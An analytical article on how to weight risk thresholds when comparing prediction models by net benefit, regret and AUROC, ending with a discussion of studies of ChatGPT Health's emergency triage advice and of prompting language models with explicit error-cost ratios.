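### Even weights are not neutral

The bounded score ranks the specific test above treat all, even though treat all has the higher net benefit at both 5% and 10%. Treat all is better at thresholds below 11.6%, and the specific test is better above that. A surgeon who considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless removal of lymph nodes would be wrong to follow the bounded score. Bounding the range excludes implausible thresholds, but the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give the remaining ones.

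Flores and colleagues prefer even weights because this requires the fewest assumptions about what happens within the range. But the result depends on what one spreads the weights over. For yes-or-no advice, average regret equals regret at the average threshold, so the effect of this choice is easy to calculate.

| Weight spread evenly over | Average threshold | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 5% to 20% | 12.5% | Specific test |
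| The log-odds of those thresholds | 11.0% | Treat all |
| Cost ratios from 4 to 19 | 9.2% | Treat all |

All three rows cover the same range of values. Flores and colleagues also offer a bounded log loss, which uses the weights in the second row, so the policy that scores best can depend on which of their two scores is used.

Zhu and colleagues propose using a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to put most weight near the most likely threshold. Their examples, Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15), both peak at 12.5%, or a cost ratio of 7. The second is narrower, which suits patients with similar values or an evaluator who is more certain about those values. Flores and colleagues object that few clinicians could say how wide the curve should be. The width matters because it changes the average threshold, which is 20% with the wider curve and about 17% with the narrower one. As a result,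 the sensitive and specific tests tie under the wider curve, but the sensitive test wins under the narrower one.

The average also doesn't show who would be worse off with the chosen test. An evaluator who reports a bounded score should include the decision curve, so that a reader with a threshold of 5% can see that the specific test is a poor choice for them.

### A test with tamoxifen

Flores and colleagues tested the bounded scores on the decision whether to offer women tamoxifen. Proposed thresholds for this decision range from 1.66%, an older standard, to 3%, which the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends. Other sources use 2%. The researchers used data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium to compare two logistic regression models, one of which used breast density, with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one XGBoost version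 with an internal decision threshold of 2%.

| | Logistic, no density | Logistic, with density | XGBoost | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |

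The modified XGBoost model has by far the worst Brier score and log loss, but the best bounded Brier score and bounded log loss. Someone choosing by AUROC would pick the logistic model with breast density.

The bounded figures look tiny partly because they appear to be totals over the interval instead of averages. If they are totals, the Brier and log loss versions both give an average regret of about 0.025 for the first three models and 0.020 for the modified one. In net benefit, the difference is between 4 and 5 net true positives per 1,000 women, which is substantial for a disease that affects fewer than 30 in 1,000.

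The table leaves out the treat-all strategy. If every woman took tamoxifen, nearly all of them would take it needlessly, each adding an average of 0.0233 in regret, so average regret would be about 0.023. The modified model has lower regret than that, but the other three have higher regret, so doctors with thresholds in this range would do better on average by offering every woman the drug than by using any of those three.

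The modified model also has the lowest regret curve around these thresholds, and Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the limits don't change the ranking. A decision curve would therefore have led to the same choice without averaging. The study is a good argument against scoring models over all thresholds, but it doesn't show that a bounded average is better than a decision curve.

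### How AUROC sets its weights

AUROC averages regret too, but over thresholds that differ from one model to the next. For a calibrated model,

AUROC = 1 − (average regret)/(2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence)),

where the thresholds in the average are the model's own stated probabilities. Suppose two calibrated models predict an outcome with a prevalence of 20%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
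| Stated risks | 10% for 80% of people, 60% for the rest | 2% for 40% of people, 32% for the rest |
| Thresholds that count towards AUROC | 10% and 60% | 2% and 32% |
| Average regret at those thresholds | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| AUROC | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Average regret from 5% to 20% | 0.073 | 0.058 |

Model A has the higher AUROC, but model B is better on average for people with thresholds between 5% and 20%. Model A's AUROC depends partly on how well the model would work for someone with a threshold of 60%. The only reason model B's AUROC doesn't is that model B never predicts a risk that high.

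Hand calls this incoherent because how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm depends on the problem, not on the model being tested. Hand compares using AUROC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's argument assumes people always use the best cut-off for their costs. They spread the costs evenly and set the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen case. Expected loss then falls in a straight line as AUROC rises, and the weights on the costs are the same for every model. This makes AUROC consistent, but not a good measure of advice. A person who would act at a 10% risk has no reason to use a cut-off drawn at random. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even a model that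 ranks everyone perfectly has an expected loss of one quarter under this scheme, entirely because of badly chosen cut-offs.

### The H measure

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of thresholds for every model tested on a problem. It calculates a model's regret at each threshold using the best available cut-off, then averages these values and rescales the result so that a useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

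Hand first suggested Beta(2,2) as a standard distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at a threshold of 50%. Some researchers who tried it were studying outcomes that affected only 2.4% or 0.032% of cases, and they saw little sense in treating the two errors equally. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore proposed Beta(1 + prevalence, 2 − prevalence), which peaks at the prevalence. They argue that it is usually worse to miss a case of the rarer kind. A bank that wrongly suspects fraud may only have to pay for a phone call, while a missed fraud can cost it thousands of dollars.

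That is plausible for fraud, but as with the Youden index, rarity is a poor guide to harm. The new distribution is also very wide. At a prevalence of 20%, its average threshold is 40%, far above anything suitable for the lymph node decision. Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend reporting a second H measure with weights based on the researcher's own knowledge of the problem. They think researchers have such knowledge more often than not. This second version is more relevant for judging advice.

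The H measure ignores miscalibration because it always uses the best cut-off. In the previous section, one chatbot's risk estimates were only a quarter of each caller's real risk. Recalibration more than doubled its net benefit at a 10% threshold but would leave its H measure unchanged. Zhu and colleagues show that a Brier score with chosen weights has one part that measures discrimination, much as the H measure does, and another that measures calibration. The evaluator needs both parts if users will act on the model's probabilities.

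## Comparing benefits between people with different values

When users have different thresholds, a model that is better for some may be worse for others. Averaging net benefit over thresholds lets some users' gains offset others' losses, which makes sense only if a unit of benefit is worth the same to everyone. Users' thresholds don't show whether it is, because a threshold determines only the ratio of B, the benefit of acting for someone who needs it, to H, the harm of acting for someone who doesn't.

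Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give the example of a preventive drug and two groups of equal size. In the first group, the drug does little good and little harm, and the threshold is 10%. The second group is frail, so both the benefit and the harm are very large, and the threshold is 11%. An even average over the two thresholds gives decisions in the first group as much weight as decisions in the second, even though far less is at stake. This matters if both groups have to share one model, but not if doctors can use a different model for each.

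### Three conventions

Net benefit sets B to 1 at every threshold, so H is t/(1 − t). Regret and the Brier score set B to 1 − t and H to t, so B and H always add up to 1. A third option is to set H to 1, so B is (1 − t)/t.

Suppose a younger man has a threshold of 10% for a prostate biopsy, with B = 9 and H = 1, and an older man has a threshold of 20%. Each convention implies a different amount at stake for the older man.

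| Convention | Older man's benefit from a found cancer | Older man's harm from a needless biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit: same B for both men | 9 | 2.25 |
| Regret: same B + H for both men | 8 | 2 |
| Same H for both men | 4 | 1 |

In every row the benefit is four times the harm, as a threshold of 20% requires.

The choice of convention can change which model ranks higher. Suppose half of a model's users have a threshold of 10% and half have a threshold of 50%. Model A leads by 0.010 in net benefit at 10%, and model B leads by 0.012 at 50%. Multiplying a lead in net benefit by 1 − t converts it to regret, and multiplying it by (1 − t)/t converts it to the third convention. Averaged over all users, B is ahead in net benefit, but A is ahead under the other two conventions.

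| Convention | A's lead at 10% | B's lead at 50% | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 0.010 | 0.012 | B, by 0.001 |
| Regret | 0.009 | 0.006 | A, by 0.0015 |
| Same H for everyone | 0.090 | 0.012 | A, by 0.039 |

Each model makes the same errors in all three rows. Model A is better overall if finding a case is worth more than 1.2 times as much to a user with a 10% threshold as to one with a 50% threshold. Net benefit counts finding a case as worth the same to both users. Regret counts it as worth 1.8 times as much to the first user, and the third convention counts it as worth 9 times as much.

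The area under the decision curve, which some researchers use as a summary, is in effect an average of net benefit, so it is valid only if a true positive is worth the same to everyone. Millard and colleagues say the area has no meaningful interpretation because net benefit can be positive or negative. Differences in what a true positive is worth to different people seem a more serious objection, because gains and losses can be averaged if they are on the same scale.

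### When each convention fits

Ångström's costs from the first section help show when each convention fits. If everyone who acts bears the cost C, and acting prevents the loss L in those who need to act, then B = L − C and H = C, and the threshold is still C/L. Regret fits if L is the same for everyone and only C varies. The third convention fits if C is the same and only L varies. Net benefit fits if L − C is the same, so that anyone with a higher C has an L that is higher by the same amount.

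For example, two people with chest pain might have the same amount to lose from an untreated heart attack, but one lives next to the hospital and the other lives two hours away. Regret is the right unit for comparing them. If they instead live on the same street, but one has another illness that limits how much treatment can help, the third convention is better.

Flores and colleagues prefer regret for this kind of reason. They argue that patients considering prostate screening may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad it is to live with the side effects of treatment. They acknowledge that their argument assumes the harm of acting is the same for sick and healthy people, and the loss from a missed case is the same at every threshold.

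Millard and colleagues test the first two conventions on three medical examples, and neither does well.

- **Statins:** A lifestyle programme combined with statins has a higher threshold than the programme alone, because it costs more and has side effects. The two error costs would have the same total for both options only if adding statins prevented no heart attacks.
- **Fractures:** Teriparatide, a drug for osteoporosis, works better than bisphosphonates but costs more, and its threshold is higher. Net benefit's convention fits only if the extra benefit and the extra cost cancel out.
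- **Prostate biopsy:** Older men have fewer years to gain from finding a cancer and a higher risk of complications. Regret's convention fits only if each extra year of age reduces the benefit by as much as it increases the harm. This may be too simple, since there is evidence that cancers found by screening are more aggressive in older men.

They consider regret the closer fit for statins because, they say, the value of a found case falls when statins are added. This looks like a slip, since by their own definitions the value rises if the extra protection is worth more than its extra cost. Suppose L is 10 and C is 0.5 for the programme alone, and L is 30 and C is 3 with statins. The thresholds are then 5% and 10%, and B rises from 9.5 to 27. Net benefit and regret would both give the decision about statins far too little weight.

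Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues apply the third convention to statins, because they think thresholds vary mainly with how well the drug works for different people. They assume that thresholds average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The net benefit of their fuller Framingham model is then higher than that of the simpler one by 0.7 true positives per 100 people, the same difference as if everyone had a threshold of 10%. So accounting for people's different stakes doesn't always change the result.

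### Is the bounded Brier score averaged net benefit?

Flores and colleagues prove that the bounded Brier score is twice the average regret over the chosen interval, as the previous section explained, but their discussion describes it as average net benefit. Their separate formula for average net benefit contains a logarithm. To convert between the two averages, an evaluator has to weight each threshold by 1 − t.

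Weighting by 1 − t matters little over a narrow range of low thresholds. Over the tamoxifen range of 1.66% to 3%, 1 − t changes by less than 2%. Over a range of 5% to 50%, the weight at the bottom is almost twice the weight at the top, which can change the ranking.

### Choosing a model without an average

A model dominates the others if it has the highest net benefit at every threshold in the range. The evaluator can then ignore units and weights, but still has to assume that the range includes every user's threshold and that the model works equally well for people with different thresholds.

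Often no model meets this standard, but the evaluator may be able to offer different models to different users. A chatbot could ask people how many needless trips they would accept to avoid one missed emergency, and adjust its advice to their answers. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest a single score for a mixed population when doctors can't tell which group a patient belongs to.

An average can hide serious harm to one group. Suppose a health service wants to replace its chest-pain chatbot. Of every 1,000 callers, 100 need treatment tonight. The old chatbot sends 95 of them to hospital, and 300 others who don't need to go. The new one sends 75 of those who need treatment and 100 of the others. A third of callers have a threshold of 5%, a third 10% and a third 20%.

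| Threshold | Net benefit, old | Net benefit, new | Change in net benefit | Reduction in regret | Gain in needless trips avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.2 | 69.7 | −9.5 | −9 | −180 |
| 10% | 61.7 | 63.9 | +2.2 | +2 | +20 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 50.0 | +30.0 | +24 | +120 |
| Average | 53.6 | 61.2 | +7.6 | +5.7 | −13.3 |

All figures are per 1,000 callers, and the last column uses the third convention, in which a needless trip is equally bad for everyone. Average net benefit and average regret both improve, so the new chatbot would look better in a report that gave only those averages. But it misses 25 emergencies instead of 5. Callers with a 5% threshold consider a missed emergency as bad as 19 needless trips. For them, the 20 extra missed emergencies are as bad as 380 needless trips, and the new chatbot prevents only 200. If a needless trip is equally bad for everyone, the new chatbot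 is worse on average too.

### Asking users

If no model dominates and everyone has to share one, the evaluator needs weights, and can get them by asking people. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) recommends discussing thresholds with clinical experts and patient focus groups. The results can depend heavily on which group the evaluator listens to.

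In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan for bowel cancer and for polyps, which can become cancerous. The enhanced scan's sensitivity was ten percentage points higher than the standard scan's, but it produced more false alarms.

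| Extra false positives accepted per extra case found (median) | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 22 | 6 |
| Cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 |

For polyps, these answers give thresholds of about 4% for patients and 14% for professionals. The researchers seem to have applied the false-positive rate to everyone screened, not just those without polyps. Correcting this would give about 6% and 18%, so patients' threshold would still be about a third of professionals'. With both groups weighted equally, the median answer for polyps was 6, the same as for professionals alone. An evaluator who used that figure would be judging a test for patients by professionals' values.

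Some answers don't yield a threshold. The patients' median for cancer was the highest number offered. About a third of those who at first refused to trade changed their minds after a reminder of the possible harms, but 30 of the 122 people analysed still wouldn't give up the extra cancer detection at any exchange rate.

Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, found similar attitudes among 1,018 UK adults, who chose between two screening programmes and no screening. About two thirds belonged to a group that mostly chose screening. The researchers' model predicts that people in this group would accept a programme with harms and no benefits 76% to 92% of the time. Only about a quarter traded benefits against harms. Some people may value the reassurance of a test or may not believe that it could have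 no benefit, so these results don't necessarily mean that most people have a threshold near zero. An evaluator who uses survey weights has to decide whether to take such answers at face value, and has to assume that the people surveyed resemble the users.

Even with accurate thresholds, comparing benefits between people requires a common unit. Boone and colleagues also asked how much people would pay for the extra sensitivity with no extra false alarms, which comes close to measuring B in pounds. For polyps, patients and professionals gave similar answers. This is weak evidence against the third convention, under which a found polyp would be worth almost four times as much to patients as to professionals. For cancer, the median patient would pay £201–500 and the median professional £101–200, although the patients had lower incomes. Money is an imperfect common unit because £200 is a bigger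 sacrifice for a poorer person. A third of patients also declined to name a price for polyps.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

In *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, Talluri and Shete (2016) propose estimating the distribution of thresholds "without the need of additional data". Their example is deciding whether to remove the seminal vesicles, glands that prostate cancer can invade, during prostate surgery. If a patient with a 30% risk has them removed, the patient's threshold must be 30% or lower, and if the patient keeps them, it must be higher. The method starts with an even distribution of thresholds and adjusts it repeatedly until it stops changing.

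In simulations, the method recovered the true distribution. It also changed the comparison between two models whose decision curves crossed. Over thresholds from 15% to 45%, one model was better below 27% and the other was better above it. The unweighted area showed no clear difference between them, but the weighted area favoured the first model. In the simulated population, about 57% of people with thresholds in this range were below 27%, although only 40% of the range is below that point.

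The claim about additional data is only partly true, because the method needs a record of what each patient decided, which a dataset for testing predictions may not contain. The method also assumes that each decision depended on the same predicted risk the evaluator uses, and that thresholds are unrelated to risk. Talluri and Shete built both assumptions into their simulations and did not test the method on real decisions. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient, but the surgeon, who has seen a worrying scan, estimates the risk at 60% and operates. The method would infer a threshold of at most 10%, even if the surgeon would never operate below 40%.

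Even when the method works, it reveals the values behind past decisions, which may be the surgeon's rather than the patient's. It also shows only how common each threshold is, so the weighted area still assumes that a true positive is worth the same to everyone.

### Equal weights

An evaluator can use equal weights without any data, but this requires assuming that thresholds are evenly spread over the range and that one of the conventions is correct. Averaging regret evenly over thresholds from 10% to 50% is the same as averaging net benefit while counting people with a 10% threshold 1.8 times as much as people with a 50% threshold. "Equal weights" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator names the unit.

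Developers can build the same assumption into a model. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) train a simple points-based score to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at thresholds chosen in advance. If each weight is the distance between neighbouring thresholds, the sum approximates the area under the decision curve. Training then favours some users over others before anyone evaluates the model, so a developer who uses this method should report the weights and the reasons for them.

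### Protecting the worst-served users

Instead of averaging across groups, an evaluator could choose the model with the highest net benefit for its worst-served group. This avoids estimating how many users have each threshold, but it still requires a common unit for comparing net benefit between groups. In the chatbot example, the model chosen depends on the convention used to set that unit.

| Harm to the worst-served group, per 1,000 callers | Old chatbot | New chatbot | Better choice |
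|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 64 (20% threshold) | 40 (20% threshold) | New |
| Same harm from a needless trip | 395 (5% threshold) | 575 (5% threshold) | Old |

Measured by regret, callers with a 20% threshold are the worst served, because they mind the old chatbot's 300 needless trips most. But if a needless trip is equally bad for everyone, callers with a 5% threshold are the worst served, because they mind missed cases most.

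Another rule is to reject any change that makes a group worse off. This requires no common unit, because it compares each group only with itself. The health service would keep the old chatbot, or offer the new one only to callers with thresholds above 9.1%, the threshold at which the two are equally good. But under this rule, a small loss to a few people can block a large gain for many others, and whatever system is already in place has an advantage.

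### Uncertainty and moral disagreement

An average is easiest to defend when the evaluator is uncertain about one person's values. Suppose a missed case is equally likely to be 19, 9 or 4 times as bad for a caller as a needless trip. The new chatbot misses 20 more cases and avoids 200 needless trips, so it is better only if this ratio is below 10. If the evaluator knows how bad a needless trip would be for this caller but not how much treatment would help, the average ratio of 10.7 is the right guide, and the old chatbot is slightly better. If the evaluator knows how much treatment would help but not how bad the trip would be, regret is the right unit and the new chatbot is better. In both cases the possible gains and losses belong to the same person, so it is reasonable to weigh them against each other. Asking the caller whether the ratio is above or below 10 would be better still.

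When the three ratios belong to three groups of callers, the same calculation results in more missed emergencies for one group so that another can avoid needless trips. Someone could accept the average as a measure of total benefit and still think this trade-off is unfair.

When members of a health board disagree morally about how much a missed case should count, there may be no common unit of benefit, because they are not describing what they personally stand to gain or lose. Averaging benefit across members would also give some more influence than others. If the harm of a needless trip is 1 for everyone, a member who considers a missed case 1,000 times as bad outweighs more than 160 colleagues who consider it 4 times as bad. With regret, that member counts for slightly less than one of those colleagues, because the harms of the two errors add up to 1 for everyone. Regret could therefore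 be a fairer way to combine the members' views, even if it is a poor measure of how much callers benefit.

If no system is best at every threshold the board members defend, the board needs a procedure that all members accept, such as a vote on the threshold. Members should see the decision curve before voting so that they know which callers would be worse off.

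## Emergency triage advice from language models

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks the company reported that about 40 million people a day were using it, some of them to decide whether they needed urgent care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York published the first independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in *Nature Medicine* that February. They found that ChatGPT Health failed to send about half of emergencies to hospital. Other researchers have since used the same cases to ask whether it misjudged the patients' risks or set too high a threshold for sending them to hospital.

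### The test of ChatGPT Health

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a test of ChatGPT Health. The researchers wrote 60 descriptions of patients across 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then produced 16 versions of each description by varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport. In each of the resulting 960 conversations, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

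In 51.6% of emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The cases it underestimated involved worsening asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In one asthma case, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. Its suicide helpline alerts were also unreliable, appearing more consistently in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves.

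Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent none of the patients with non-urgent complaints to the emergency department, but advised 64% of them to take steps such as booking an appointment when they only needed to rest at home. Those errors concern whether to seek any care, which is a separate decision from whether to go to the emergency department.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents how the product performs in practice. The instructions did forbid ChatGPT Health from asking questions, which it could normally do. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with real users, because their descriptions would be less complete than those written by clinicians.

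### Four emergencies in 16 versions

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the 51.6% miss rate comes from four descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, with test results included in one of each. Each description had 16 versions, making 64 emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed 33 of them, including 28 of the 32 asthma cases. The figure excludes 128 textbook emergencies, which were in a supplementary set. If ChatGPT Health caught all of those, it caught 159 of 192 clear emergencies, or 83%.

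Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the original 60 descriptions to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the descriptions and the form of the answers. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Description | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
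| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Two of the six models acted as judges, and all the misses in rewritten free text were replies they had coded as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the ketoacidosis patient without test results, a typical reply was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to code the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

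The description doesn't show whether the patient's ketones are high, because nobody has measured them. A patient who followed the reply and found a high reading would go to hospital, so counting the reply as a miss probably overstates the harm. About 60% of the free-text replies were conditional like this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so a model can ask questions before the evaluator scores its advice.

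The answer format can also shift results in the other direction. On a separate asthma case, written by language models under a doctor's direction, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a lettered option and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Because each format produces a new reply, the experiments can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges coded it.

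### Asking for probabilities and decisions separately

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it underestimates the risk, or because its risk threshold for sending someone to hospital is too high. Better medical knowledge would fix the first problem, and a lower threshold would fix the second. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tried to distinguish these two causes.

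Their main analysis used 576 of the 960 cases, made up of the 64 emergencies and 512 cases that were clearly not emergencies. Like Ramaswamy and colleagues, they left out the other 384, in which doctors were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within a day or two. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning (the amount of working a model does before it answers). The models were GPT-5-mini (reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health), GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.

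For each case, a language model estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed emergency care now. The question didn't mention costs or what the patient might do. In a separate conversation, the model read the same case and answered yes or no to whether the patient should go to the emergency department. A logistic regression of the decisions on the probabilities gave the threshold t that best explained the decisions. If a model mostly answers "yes" when its stated probability is above 20% and "no" when it is below, its decisions imply a cost ratio of 4.

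With high reasoning, the four models in the main comparison had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, so they gave nearly every emergency a higher probability than nearly every other case. Their decisions varied more. When the researchers stated no priorities, all the models except GPT-5-mini caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital needlessly. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that these differences come mostly from the tradeoffs implicit in each model's decisions, and much less from how well each model recognises an emergency.

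The AUROCs are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the 576 cases are versions of just 36 descriptions, 4 of them emergencies. That gives 128 different pairs of an emergency and a non-emergency to rank. A model could rank these almost perfectly and still fail to recognise other kinds of emergency. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled individual cases, which treats 16 versions of one patient as 16 patients.

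A broader analysis of 1,248 cases added the supplementary set and counted the doubtful cases as emergencies. The same four models had lower AUROCs, from 0.88 to 0.94. Doctors thought that waiting a day or two might be acceptable in 448 of the 640 cases counted as emergencies, so these AUROCs measure agreement with a more cautious policy as well as the ability to recognise danger.

### What the default cost ratios mean

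Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 cases to estimate each model's default cost ratio, because this calculation compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and needs no labels from doctors. All the defaults favoured avoiding missed emergencies, some moderately and some strongly. They differed between models and changed with the level of reasoning, so a clinic that switched to a newer model or a faster setting could change its triage policy without knowing it. A single threshold generally matched between 80% and 100% of the decisions.

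A cost ratio recovered this way is based on the model's stated probabilities, which may be wrong. The miscalibrated chatbot in an earlier section stated a quarter of each caller's real risk. If it sent people to hospital at a stated risk of 10%, this method would give a cost ratio of 9. But those people's real risk would be 40%, and a threshold of 40% corresponds to a cost ratio of 1.5. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated, so the recovered ratios may not reliably show how many needless trips the models' advice allows for each emergency caught.

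Miscalibration might also explain an apparent conflict in the results. All the recovered defaults favoured avoiding missed emergencies, yet Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to "an implicit preference against over-referral". Both could be true if GPT-5-mini's probabilities for these emergencies were too low.

### Stating a cost ratio in the prompt

The researchers then told the models how to weigh the two errors. They used seven ratios, ranging from treating a needless referral as 100 times as bad as a missed emergency to the reverse. After each instruction, they inferred the ratio from the models' new decisions and compared it with the stated one.

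| Models | Effect of the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Decisions matched it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Decisions matched it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with little or no reasoning | Decisions barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Decisions moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

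A few lines of text telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. In the broader analysis, the increase was roughly 30%, with slightly more needless referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally causes more needless referrals, so the first result suggests that the instruction did more than change the threshold. It may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

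Yamin and colleagues say they stated the ratios in ordinary language, as a clinical service might, but the prompt they print is more technical. It assigns a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to a needless visit, tells the model it has training in decision analysis, and asks for the decision with the lowest expected cost. A prompt that gave the threshold instead, 0.09 in this case, worked about as well. Neither prompt tests how the model would respond to a worried parent who typed "I'd rather be safe than sorry".

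The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues used is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions and safeguards. They also acknowledge that GPT-5-mini isn't the same product, although its decisions agreed with ChatGPT Health's published answers more than any other model's did, which supports using it as a stand-in.

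The threshold explains only part of ChatGPT Health's shortfall. It caught fewer emergencies than a single cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same false-alarm rate of 10%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied a consistent tradeoff between missed emergencies and false alarms. The question format is another possible cause, since ChatGPT Health had to choose among four answers, while GPT-5-mini answered a yes-or-no question.

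Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models under a range of stated priorities, because a single default result can make a model look unsafe when a different instruction would fix the problem. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage advice for Nigerian primary care, partly follows this recommendation by scoring each model's answers under three sets of error costs. But it uses the same prompt each time, so it doesn't test whether a model can adjust its advice to those costs.

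### Calculating the net benefit

Comparing ChatGPT Health with a hypothetical cautious system shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The cautious system catches every emergency but needlessly sends 28% of other patients to hospital. Both rates are the upper ends of the ranges that Yamin and colleagues report for other models, and they may not come from the same model.

| Per 1,000 cases, 111 of them emergencies | Emergencies caught | Needless trips | Accuracy |
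|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 53 | 89 | 85% |
| Cautious system | 111 | 249 | 75% |
| Treat all | 111 | 889 | 11% |
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 89% |

ChatGPT Health is ten percentage points more accurate than the cautious system, but sending nobody to hospital would be more accurate than either, just as never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate than Finley's forecasts. Ranking these options by net benefit gives a different order.

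| Threshold | ChatGPT Health | Cautious system | Treat all | Treat none | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.7 | 98.0 | 64.3 | 0 | Cautious system |
| 10% | 43.5 | 83.5 | 12.3 | 0 | Cautious system |
| 20% | 31.1 | 48.9 | −111.1 | 0 | Cautious system |
| 30% | 15.2 | 4.4 | −269.8 | 0 | ChatGPT Health |
| 40% | −5.9 | −54.8 | −481.5 | 0 | Treat none |

The figures are net true positives per 1,000 cases. The cautious system catches 58 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health but sends 160 more people to hospital needlessly, or about 2.8 needless trips for each extra emergency caught. It is therefore the better of the two at thresholds below about 0.27. ChatGPT Health is the best choice between 0.27 and about 0.38, and above that, staying at home regardless of the advice is better. At thresholds below about 0.07, sending everyone to hospital is better than following ChatGPT Health.

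The result doesn't depend much on how one combines the reported rates. Even the least favourable combination, a system that catches 94% of emergencies and sends 28% of non-emergencies to hospital, has a higher net benefit than ChatGPT Health at every threshold below 24%. Few people with chest pain or trouble breathing would want to be more than 24% sure of an emergency before going to hospital.

It depends much more on prevalence. Emergencies make up 11% of these cases because of the descriptions the researchers wrote and the cases they left out. They are probably rarer among real users. The next table changes the prevalence and keeps both systems' error rates fixed.

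| Prevalence of emergencies | Cautious system best | ChatGPT Health best | Treat none best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Below 27% | 27% to 38% | Above 38% |
| 5% | Below 13% | 13% to 20% | Above 20% |
| 2% | Below 5.6% | 5.6% to 8.9% | Above 8.9% |

If only 2% of users had an emergency, someone with a threshold of 10% would do better to ignore both systems, because fewer than 10% of the people advised to go to hospital would need to go.

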